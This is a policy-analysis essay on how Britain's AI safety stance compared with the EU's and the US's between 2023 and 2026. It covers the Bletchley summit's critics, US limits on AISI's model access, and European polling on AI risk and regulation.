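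Online safety is more sensitive. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content and protecting children, and American officials object that such rules amount to censorship and discriminate against American companies. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before Burnham took office, British diplomats told Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms. Burnham had earlier indicated that he wanted stricter enforcement and less of what Kirkwood calls "tech boosterism".

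Kirkwood reasonably worries that ministers might give up regulatory powers for a deal of doubtful benefit. But the concessions under discussion concerned taxes and protections for ordinary users, such as children on social media. These are closer to the rights framing and had almost nothing to do with frontier AI. American trade pressure could therefore have tilted British policy towards frontier risk without anyone in Washington intending it, because model testing was not among the concessions Trump's negotiators wanted.

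### Burnham and Trump at the United Nations

That changed in the autumn of 2026. At the start of September, a White House official said the United States would press other members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain was due to take over the group's presidency from the United States in December.

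Trump and Burnham both addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that people who had predicted death from global warming were now predicting that AI would kill everyone. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* also reports that leaders of more than 20 countries had just asked for binding safety measures, without American or Chinese support.

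Burnham spoke a few hours later (Burnham (2026), *PM speech at UNGA*). He offered Britain as an "honest broker", saying it was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU and worked with China, India and Brazil. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes this as a bridge between Washington and Brussels, a narrower role than he proposed. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe development. He also said that people's warnings about AI had to be heeded.

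In the same speech he announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) noted that he gave no details.

Burnham's plan challenged Trump less than the contrast between their speeches suggests. He modelled it on the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles and each applied them at home in its own way. A government that rejected any global regulator could more easily accept such an arrangement. Burnham also left it to others to ask for binding rules. But he publicly asked for international standards hours after Trump had dismissed the idea. If his government had been intent on copying Washington, it could have talked only about cancer diagnosis and growth.

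### Losing and regaining access to models

Burnham told the assembly that AISI worked "hand in glove with the US". Within three days it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them.

According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber security policy. A senior official said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models, and explained the policy partly by saying "they're American companies". The security argument had some force, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and a foreign government might keep what it learns to itself.

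Anthropic had already left AISI out of testing for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain American organisations. The institute had assessed an earlier version of Mythos. De Zoete, Sunak's former adviser and by then AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions in a month on which Anthropic had not submitted a model.

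British officials played down the damage, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But the request exposed AISI's dependence on the US government, which in 2026 was deciding what the agency could test. Sunak's critics had partly missed this dependence in 2023, when they feared that companies would make that decision.

The Americans reversed the policy in October. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which relays a report in *The Telegraph*, treats this as a softer American line on international safety work. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He partly credited a meeting that King Charles had hosted for ministers and technology executives. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was confident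 AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Where Britain followed and where it did not

The strongest evidence that Britain copied the United States is its lack of an AI law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but Starmer's government had introduced no such bill by the time he left office. In *AI Report Card Update!*, an article for the law firm Lewis Silkin, Davé (2026) suspects a "Washington effect", in which American hostility to new rules discouraged other governments, most visibly Britain's, from passing them. The timing fits this explanation, since ministers lost their urgency as Trump returned to power.

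But Davé offers this as a suspicion and cites no minister or document. British governments had also declined to legislate while Biden was in office, including when he imposed duties on the same companies. American pressure can help explain why Labour did not keep its promise, but the preference for not legislating predated Trump's second term and came partly from within Britain.

Incident reporting gives a little more support to the idea that Britain followed the United States. On 9 October 2026 Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Ten days later the British government tabled its amendment on AI security incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers may have felt safer acting once the Americans had moved. But both governments were also reacting to the same attacks by AI agents that summer, which would explain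 the similar timing without any copying.

Britain also joined the American effort to secure the supply of chips, energy and other things AI depends on, signing a declaration in San Francisco in November with the United States and eight other countries. This hardly separates Britain from the continent, because Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Britain was moving closer to Brussels at the same time. techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* describes plans for a digital partnership with the EU that would start in early 2027 and could cover AI security and safety. Britain also agreed to match the results of EU measures for any supply chain where the two sides chose to cooperate.

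The idea that Britain copied the United States is weakest on model testing and ministers' statements about loss of control. AISI kept working after Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss safety, and the British government fought to restore its access when American officials cut it off. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Burnham read MPs a warning from the institute, two months after Trump had mocked such warnings. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's staff as believing, though "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The staff saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

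Burnham still needed American consent for the international agreement he wanted. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek news article on enikos.gr that recounts Politico's reporting, describes his government as trying to balance the American administration's resistance to international rules against increasingly dark warnings from the AI laboratories. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions wanted something like a "coalition of the willing", the phrase used for the countries supporting Ukraine. Burnham was expected to avoid any substantial move when he took over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December, and instead to begin private talks aimed at an agreement at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027.

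## Which British think tanks contested the frontier-risk framing, and with what effect?

Sunak's focus on frontier risk had critics in London who wanted much the same things as rights campaigners in Brussels. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the most prominent think tank among them, argued that "AI safety" should include harm from systems already in use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued for more attention to extreme risks, and the Tony Blair Institute later tried to combine the two agendas. The critics may have helped get bias and elections onto the Bletchley programme, but Sunak's government adopted none of the new legal protections they wanted.

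### Three think tanks and their proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, according to BusinessCloud's *UK’s AI regulation plan insufficient, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. In July 2023 it answered the government's white paper with 18 recommendations. Lawyers it had commissioned found that existing law did not properly protect people from harmful decisions made with AI, or help them get redress. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) added that no regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, and that oversight of policing and education was uneven. Its main proposals were:

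- an AI ombudsman to take up complaints from people with nowhere else to go
- a legal duty on regulators to apply the white paper's five principles and report to Parliament on their progress
- powers to set safety requirements for developers before their products reach the market
- compulsory reporting by developers of foundation models
- changes to a data protection bill, then before Parliament, that would have loosened the rules on automated decisions

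This programme would have brought Britain much closer to the AI Act. The institute expected AI regulation to need funding similar to that of regulators in fields such as aviation and medicines, which had budgets of tens of millions of pounds a year or more.

The institute welcomed the money for AI safety, and suggested that documented harms and "putative 'existential' risks" would probably need the same institutions. It also called for compulsory reporting, as did a paper on frontier regulation that Anderljung and colleagues published that month. Ministers did not accept the proposal.

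CLTR is a London think tank that tries to make governments better prepared for extreme risks and has had support from effective-altruist donors. In 2021 it published *Future Proof*, the report that a minister praised. In August 2023 it produced a briefing paper with the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, setting out a framework to inform the government's policy on AI risk (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023). Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote it, had also helped lead the work on *Frontier AI Regulation*. CLTR therefore had people writing for officials about both the concept of frontier AI and the British response to it while the Taskforce was taking shape.

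CLTR later moved on to emergency planning. Its September 2025 report examined whether Britain was ready for major AI incidents, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Whittaker describes the report in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon. Ministers announced work on a response to such incidents 13 months after the report came out. The report may have helped, but by then AI agents had attacked real organisations, and those attacks alone would have been enough to prompt the announcement.

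The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former Labour prime minister, has received large donations from the foundation of Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison. It treats AI mainly as a means to growth and better public services. In September 2024, while Labour ministers were drafting a bill on frontier AI, it brought together people from companies, universities and campaign groups to write a joint position. Its *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) supported a narrow frontier bill only if ministers also gave existing regulators more money and published a timetable for closing other gaps in the law.

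The group wanted Parliament to make AISI independent by statute but not to make it a regulator, because companies might cooperate less with a regulator. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, since ministers had intended to make that body independent but never did. It also advised against presenting AISI's role purely as a matter of national security.

Starmer's government did not introduce the bill, and it gave AISI a narrower security role five months after the paper appeared. The think tank had close ties to the governing party and its paper combined the two agendas, but ministers did not adopt the result.

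### Objections to the Bletchley agenda

Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute published their case for a broader summit on 7 September 2023. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, divided AI harms into four kinds:

- accidents, such as a program that discriminates when it sifts job applications
- deliberate misuse
- harm in the making of AI, such as poor working conditions and damage to the environment
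- changes to society as a whole, such as the concentration of economic power

They warned that a definition of safety based on extreme risks would leave all existing AI systems out of scope. That was an exaggeration, because the summit's agenda included the misuse of models already on sale, and delegates concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks slightly easier for unskilled people. But the warning was accurate for most systems used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

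Their better argument was that risk depends heavily on where and how people use a system, so a program far behind the frontier can do serious harm in a new setting. A laboratory test will miss some of that harm. Their colleague Andrew Strait had already complained that "frontier model" was "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models ungoverned, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

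On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Signatories included the American and European trade union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Mozilla. Some people associated with the Alan Turing Institute signed as individuals.

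The letter, which the TUC published in full, called the summit "a closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. Its examples of present harm included "being fired from your job by algorithm" and being unfairly profiled for a loan because of a postcode. Its one clear demand was for affected communities and a wide range of experts to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and afterwards. It did not propose a law or ask Sunak to drop the subject of extreme risk. The signatories thought dealing with present harms would prepare governments for future ones.

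The government's list of confirmed attendees supports only part of this complaint. It includes 46 organisations under academia and civil society, and 40 companies and industry bodies. Among the 46 were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, the researcher Stephanie Hare was wrong to call civil society "noticeably absent", but she was right about trade unions. The list included no unions and none of the three organisations that had coordinated the letter. Many of the 46 were universities, and several others, including CLTR and the Center for AI Safety, specialised in extreme risks.

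In Berlin, Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch made a similar case about power in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*. He argued that catastrophic risks already had the attention of journalists, donors and technology companies, so governments should focus on people nobody else was listening to. He noted that technology companies had spent 113 million euros on lobbying the EU in a year, while one of the main charitable funds for European groups working on AI spent about 2 million. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a whole industry against a single fund, but the real gap was certainly large.

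Marsh accepted that governments should consider national security risks even when they are speculative. He thought the summit's results could also be useful in Brussels, since government testing could reduce the AI Act's reliance on companies checking themselves. He proposed that Britain specialise instead in giving the public a say in how AI develops, with the new safety institute using citizens' assemblies to do so.

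The right also had objections. The day after the summit, an article on ConservativeHome, a website read by Conservative Party activists, accused ministers of abandoning real concerns for "sci-fi narratives" and called for them to discuss unemployment, inequality and stress at work. Unlike the Ada Lovelace Institute, which saw gaps in Britain's sector-by-sector regulation, the article described it as a model that Sunak should have promoted to other countries. It acknowledged that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but proposed leaving existential risk to philosophers. That division is hard to maintain, because the tests that would detect the first danger are much the same as those that might give early warning of the second.

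BCS, the professional body for British computing, objected to the pessimism itself. More than 1,300 people signed its letter asking the government to recognise AI as a force for good, not an existential threat. Sunak therefore faced opposition from people who thought AI was already harming workers, people who wanted lighter regulation and people who thought the danger was overblown. They agreed that he was focusing on the wrong issue but would have disagreed about what should replace it.

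### What changed before the summit and after it

The summit's agenda became somewhat broader during the autumn of 2023.

| Date | Document | Place of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Five objectives | None mentioned |
| 25 September | Introduction to the summit | Focus on misuse and loss of control; bias, misinformation and job losses left to other forums and to each country |
| 16 October | Programme | One of four sessions on risk covers bias, elections, crime, online safety and global inequality |
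| 1 November | Summary of the sessions | Effects on democracy, rights and equality described as an "existential threat" |
| 2 November | Chair's summary | Many participants want present harms tackled at the same time; AISI to study bias and misinformation |

The open letter cannot have prompted the fourth session on risk, because the government had published the programme two weeks earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations and Michelle Donelan's meeting with civil society groups both came early enough to have prompted it. Officials also heard about bias, deepfakes and jobs during a series of 24 events before the summit, though some of these took place after the programme came out. No published document shows which of these persuaded officials to hold the session, or whether they had always intended to hold it.

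The concession was limited. The introduction to the summit, last updated on 31 October, still named misuse and loss of control as the two areas of focus. The new session covered only frontier AI's effects on society, which excluded simpler systems such as a hiring program that marks women down.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who was sympathetic to the critics, chaired that session. The summary in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records the participants' view that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Like Kamala Harris that week, they used Sunak's vocabulary to describe different harms. They also asked governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability applied to AI, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute had in July.

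The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) included bias and misinformation among the risks that the new AISI would explore. This commitment was the summit's most useful result for the critics, but the government took bias out of the institute's focus about 15 months later, in February 2025.

The critics gained less on funding and law. According to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, by September 2024 the government had set aside £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. The comparison is imperfect because the regulators also have their general budgets and the two sums cover different periods. But £10 million for all the regulators was far below what the Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended. The data protection bill the institute opposed did not become law before the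 2024 election, but Labour's replacement also relaxed the rules on automated decisions.

### Do severe risks crowd out present ones?

The critics all claimed that talk of extinction diverts attention or resources from people whom AI is harming now. This could mean public concern, ministers' time, or money and staff.

Public concern is the easiest of these to measure. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, a source of harm today or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that such stories don't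 make the public forget about bias, at least in the short term. It is little evidence of how they affect a prime minister's schedule, because time spent on one subject can't be spent on another.

The chair's summary records that delegates at Bletchley also saw addressing frontier risks as "not mutually exclusive" with addressing existing ones. Davies and Birtwistle had written in September that this "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release, accountability for developers and public involvement would help with many kinds of risk.

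This reply works better for some measures than for others. A duty to report large models, or a rule on who is liable when AI causes harm, would help with both cyberattacks and discrimination. Specialist testing is harder to apply to both. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen shows almost nothing about how an employer's software treats women, which depends on the employer's data and on what managers do with the scores. The Tony Blair Institute's group suggested letting AISI pass what it learned about models to sector regulators, which would be a partial remedy.

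The government relied on international bodies and the white paper's regulators to deal with bias and job losses. If the Ada Lovelace Institute was right about the gaps in British regulation, the British system could not yet handle these problems.

Even so, there is little direct evidence that frontier work took money or people from work on present harms. Showing this would require finding a bias programme that lost its budget to the Taskforce, or officials who moved from one to the other. The data ethics centre is a poor example because it was already in decline. AISI's retreat from bias is a better example, but the government justified it on security grounds, not by the risk of extinction.

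### Which critics ministers heard

The dispute weakens any explanation that treats present harm as a continental concern and extinction as a British one. Britain had well-organised campaigners on social harm, including a specialist institute, the trade unions and the main civil liberties groups. Their arguments were close to those of EDRi and AlgorithmWatch, and some organisations campaigned in both Britain and continental Europe. The British government's position in 2023 therefore owed more to which advisers ministers listened to than to any national consensus about AI.

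However, an invitation to Bletchley is a poor measure of who was heard. The Ada Lovelace Institute attended, and it was on the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list of participants the following May, but officials had chosen Bletchley's subject before delegates arrived. According to the introduction to the summit, preparations began in early September. Sunak's two representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, opened discussions with other countries and leading frontier AI organisations, while Donelan met civil society groups separately. The companies therefore had direct contact with the prime minister's organisers that most of the critics lacked.

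Whether access came first is less clear. In June, Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety, so he may have sent his representatives to the frontier companies because he was already worried about frontier models. In that case, access was partly a result of his decision, not just a cause of it. The available remedies may also have mattered, since ministers could pay for frontier testing without passing a law, while most of the Ada Lovelace Institute's programme needed legislation.

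Critics in Brussels had an advantage over those in London because they had a bill to amend. When EDRi thought the draft AI Act too weak, it could send legislators new wording for particular clauses, and members of the European Parliament could put it to a vote. Nobody could table an amendment to the agenda of Sunak's summit, so the unions and campaigners wrote him a letter.

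## Did the British and continental publics see AI risk differently?

The unions and campaigners who wrote to Sunak wanted him to listen to the people AI would affect, and surveys give some idea of what those people thought. By 2025 Britons were more pessimistic about AI than people in most of the EU countries surveyed, especially about jobs. But few people in any of these countries named AI as a likely cause of human extinction, and Britons were among the strongest supporters of regulation, which Sunak had declined to introduce. Public opinion therefore does little to explain why he and the continent's leaders took different positions in 2023.

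### The same questions in several countries

In 2025 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in Britain and nine EU countries the same questions about how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel" and how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Interviewers telephoned adults in all ten countries as part of a survey of 28,333 people outside the United States, which ran from 8 January to 26 April, according to Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). The percentages below come from Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). The last two columns combine people who had "a lot of" trust with those who had "some".

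| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | Trust own country to regulate AI | Trust the EU to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 37 | 42 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 22 | 38 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 57 | 56 |
| Spain | 39 | 38 | 55 | 61 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 53 | 44 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 68 | 68 |
| Hungary | 33 | 47 | 56 | 56 |
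| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 55 | 54 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 70 | 71 |

On this evidence, British opinion was typical of Europe. The share of people who were worried was four points higher in Britain than in France, the median of the nine countries, and that gap could be due to chance in samples of this size. Italy and Germany, by contrast, were 21 points apart. Britons also trusted the EU to regulate AI almost exactly as much as they trusted their own country, and rather more than the French trusted either the EU or France.

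Britain looks much more unusual in YouGov's polls, which surveyed almost 25,000 people in 12 countries in September and December 2025. The German part of the September round covered 1,001 adults between 23 September and 1 October, according to YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025). English, Posthofen and colleagues, who analysed the results for YouGov, subtracted the share of people who thought AI had been bad for society from the share who thought it had been good. Britain scored −23, France −13 and Germany −5. Poland, the Netherlands and Italy were close to zero, while Romania scored +17 and Spain +20. Britain was the most negative European country in the survey, but its 10-point gap with France was much smaller than the 33-point gap between France and Spain.

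YouGov had found a similar order in August 2025, when it asked people in nine countries whether AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

| Country | Benefits greater (%) | Drawbacks greater (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 28 | 31 |
| France | 31 | 27 |
| Germany | 35 | 24 |
| Italy | 36 | 22 |
| Denmark | 42 | 14 |
| Spain | 49 | 18 |

Worry about jobs accounts for a good part of British pessimism. YouGov reported that 66 per cent of Britons in the August survey expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, the joint highest share of the nine countries. Britain's net score for AI's perceived effect on job security so far was −56, while Italy's and Spain's were slightly positive.

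YouGov also asked in August which dangers were "the most likely to cause human extinction" and let people choose up to three from a list. *Artificial Intelligence* (YouGov, 2025), which covers the American part of the survey, gives the full wording. In each country, between 9 and 16 per cent chose robots or AI, compared with 53 to 65 per cent for nuclear war. Britain therefore differed from each of the five EU countries by at most seven points on AI. On average, slightly more people chose the death of the bees than robots or AI. If the British government's position in 2023 had reflected a national fear of extinction, Britain should have stood out on this question, unless that fear had faded by 2025.

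More recent figures come from the AI Monitor, a 32-country survey by the pollster Ipsos. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 29 per cent of Britons said in 2026 that products and services using AI excited them, while Ipsos (2026) gives 37 per cent for Germany. But almost equal shares, 38 per cent of Britons and 37 per cent of Germans, thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks. A year earlier the German figure had been 49 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by a Stanford University institute, records a 12-point rise in Germany between 2022 and 2025. The fall in 2026 cancelled that rise, so a gap between Britain and Germany can depend on which year one picks.

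Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland as English-speaking countries that are anxious about AI. Ireland is in the EU and subject to the AI Act, and Canada's government had chosen a general bill on AI, so the division in public mood does not follow the division between governments.

In a nine-country survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate, 46 per cent of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with an average of 35 per cent across seven continental countries, according to Social Europe. The average hides differences between those countries, such as the one between France and Spain. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent gave a neutral answer or said they did not know.

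The article suggests that continental Europeans were less hostile because Europe isn't leading the race to build frontier models and hasn't yet seen job losses blamed on AI. It also reports that only 37 per cent of Britons used a chatbot every week, compared with 65 per cent of Spaniards. A single survey can't show whether people avoid AI because they dislike it or see only its drawbacks because they rarely use it.

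### How much depends on the question

Spain and Britain tied in Pew's survey, with 39 per cent of each more concerned than excited, but were at opposite ends of the European results in YouGov's. Italy had the most worried public in Pew's survey but leaned slightly positive in YouGov's. Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life and offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, which many people chose. YouGov asked people to judge AI's effects. A Spaniard who thinks AI has done more good than harm can still worry about its growing use. Pew also interviewed people by telephone, while YouGov surveyed its own panel, so the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

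Results from different survey questions cannot be compared directly, because, as GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns, findings depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask. YouGov put the same question to Britons and continental Europeans, and Britons were keener on regulation, with 78 per cent preferring it to free development. Comparing that figure with one from Eurobarometer, the EU's own polling series, could wrongly suggest that continental Europeans were keener. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 summary in which 84 per cent of Europeans wanted careful management of AI at work, to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent.

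Poll answers about extinction are especially sensitive to wording. When YouGov asked people in 2023 to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, about 17 per cent included AI (cited in Rethink Priorities, 2024). When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, instead asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15 per cent, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. Both polls can be accurate, because YouGov's figure is the share of people who chose AI, while the Rethink Priorities figures are people's estimates of a probability. Someone who thinks AI has a 15 per cent chance of ending humanity may still choose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic from YouGov's list, and someone who thinks extinction almost impossible may choose AI as the least unlikely cause.

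A politician could therefore cite the first result to argue that the public is unconcerned about extinction, or the second to argue that it sees a serious danger. A ranking question still works for comparing countries if everyone answers the same one, but it measures how people rank AI against other dangers and is a poor measure of how frightened they are.

### Support for regulation

YouGov's autumn 2025 survey asked people whether it was more important that governments "put effective regulations in place", even if AI then developed more slowly, or that new technology "can be developed freely, even if this means that the industry is less regulated".

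| Country | Prefer regulation (%) | Prefer free development (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78 | 8 |
| Spain | 73 | 16 |
| Germany | 59 | 19 |
| Romania | 55 | 20 |

The word "effective" probably raised support, since few people would favour ineffective rules. The question also didn't ask people to consider a particular law or its costs. But the wording was the same in every country, so the differences between countries are more informative than the totals.

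Support for rules did not depend on fear of AI. Spaniards were the most positive about the technology and still chose regulation by a wide margin, and the question did not mention catastrophe. The British figure is closer to support for what the Ada Lovelace Institute and the unions had asked Sunak for, or for something like the AI Act, and does not show that the public shared his view of the danger.

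Britons also wanted their government to enforce rules on large technology companies, even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump. English and colleagues report that they preferred this to a softer approach by 75 per cent to 9, compared with 64 to 11 in Germany and 53 to 17 in France. The questions differed slightly, because Britons judged what Britain should do, while Germans and the French judged what the EU should do. Dislike of Trump must also explain some of the result. Even so, British ministers who hesitated to regulate American companies were not following their voters.

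The British public also shared many of the concerns behind the rights framing. Ipsos found in 2026 that only 38 per cent of Britons trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, compared with a 32-country average of 55 per cent, and that 37 per cent trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The average includes many countries far more enthusiastic about AI than any in western Europe, so these figures do not prove that Britons worried about bias more than the French or Germans did.

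### Did British concern rise before the government's turn?

The comparisons between Britain and the continent so far come mostly from 2025 and 2026, well after Sunak changed his policy. In an older British series, YouGov asked people in 2016 and 2022 which possible causes of extinction their government should plan for. The share that wanted plans for robots or AI rose from 27 to 43 per cent, the largest increase for any danger on the list.

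Concern had therefore grown before ChatGPT existed and before ministers took an interest, but it was still modest. More Britons wanted plans for an asteroid strike (57 per cent) or the disappearance of bees (72 per cent) than for AI. In the same poll of 1,747 adults, YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022), 51 per cent thought an environmental cause of extinction more likely and 27 per cent a technological one, a category that included nuclear weapons as well as AI. In July that year ministers told regulators to set hypothetical AI risks aside. If rising public concern was moving the government towards frontier risk, its effect was still small.

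Two polls six years apart cannot show whether opinion jumped in spring 2023, when the open letters were in the news. A brief burst of alarm then might have encouraged Sunak. But official polling suggests that Britons' expectations changed little afterwards. In August 2025, 41 per cent of adults in Britain agreed that AI would benefit them, a share that had been broadly stable since the question was first asked in November 2023 (ONS, 2025). On the Ipsos question about benefits and drawbacks, British opinion became five points more favourable between 2022 and 2025. People can expect to benefit from AI and still fear a catastrophe, so neither series directly measures fear of extinction. But neither shows a lasting turn against AI in the year when ministers became alarmed.

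Enthusiasm later fell in Britain and Germany at the same time, with the share of people excited by AI products dropping eight percentage points in each country between 2025 and 2026. Ipsos published the German results on 21 July 2026, the same month AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so its interviews were too early to show how that attack or that autumn's incidents affected opinion.

### Which warnings move people

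Extinction would have been an odd choice for Sunak if he had wanted a popular cause. Trippenbach and his co-authors tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 people, all in the United States, on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Forcing people to choose avoids a common problem with rating scales, which let respondents call every message important.

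Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six. Weapons may have scored better than extinction because people can picture an attack.

The test only compared messages with each other, so even the best ones may have moved few people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score, and a better-written warning about extinction might have done less badly. British or German respondents might also have answered differently.

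The researchers are campaigners who want to mobilise the public on AI risk, and they had already identified jobs and children as promising themes in earlier research, so they had some reason to welcome this result. But they also take the danger of extinction seriously, and would presumably have been glad to find that it persuaded people.

In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the United States, but their paper combines the results, so it doesn't show how the countries differed. It does show that people can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. They report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet respondents in their own survey ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

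They argue that officials, companies and institutions mostly decide policy on issues that voters do not rank highly. This fits 2023 well. Sunak could talk about extinction, and French and German ministers about their start-ups, with little risk that voters would punish them for what they emphasised.

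## Was the split in 2023 as sharp as it was described?

Voters left leaders fairly free to choose what to emphasise about AI. British and European leaders differed most in the institutions they funded, and their speeches were closer than critics suggested. The usual account, in which British leaders focused on the risk of extinction and European leaders on rights, doesn't separate speeches, institutions and laws. It is misleading about law, because the EU adopted binding rules for frontier models as well as for uses such as hiring, while Britain passed no AI law for either.

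### What leaders said

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in full to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She first praised the EU's record on digital rights and said that the same should be true for AI. She expected AI to improve healthcare and productivity, but told members not to underestimate "the very real threats", and then read out the sentence about extinction, pandemics and nuclear war. She added that AI was moving faster than its developers had expected, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

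Six days earlier, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce had published its first progress report, which did not use the word "extinction". Anyone who read only those two texts would have concluded that the Commission was more worried than the Taskforce.

Her remedies were less dramatic. Her "number one priority" was for AI to develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way". For this she relied on the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the extinction statement. She also wanted minimum global standards and an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the UN's climate science panel. She proposed the panel seven weeks before the governments at Bletchley agreed to support a regular scientific report. The one new AI measure she announced would let start-ups train their models on the EU's supercomputers.

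Von der Leyen evidently thought the frontier-risk argument respectable enough to include in her most important speech of the year. But it took up one sentence in a long address that also covered energy, migration and Ukraine, and it led to no new body or budget. The British statement of 24 May, which listed "existential threats" among topics discussed with three company heads, was worded no more strongly. Unlike von der Leyen, Sunak followed it with a summit and a testing team.

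Press coverage may have made the contrast look sharper than it was. The Next Web put digital rights in the headline of its report on her speech. The report listed extinction among several growing concerns but did not mention that she had quoted the statement.

At Bletchley in November, von der Leyen came closer to Sunak's language. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she said she did not know how close machines were to reasoning, but that AI safety was becoming "much more complex". She also called for safety standards "accepted worldwide", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Ursula von der Leyen highlights issue of responsibility*. Guests usually talk about their host's subject, so these remarks are weaker evidence of her priorities than her speech to the European Parliament.

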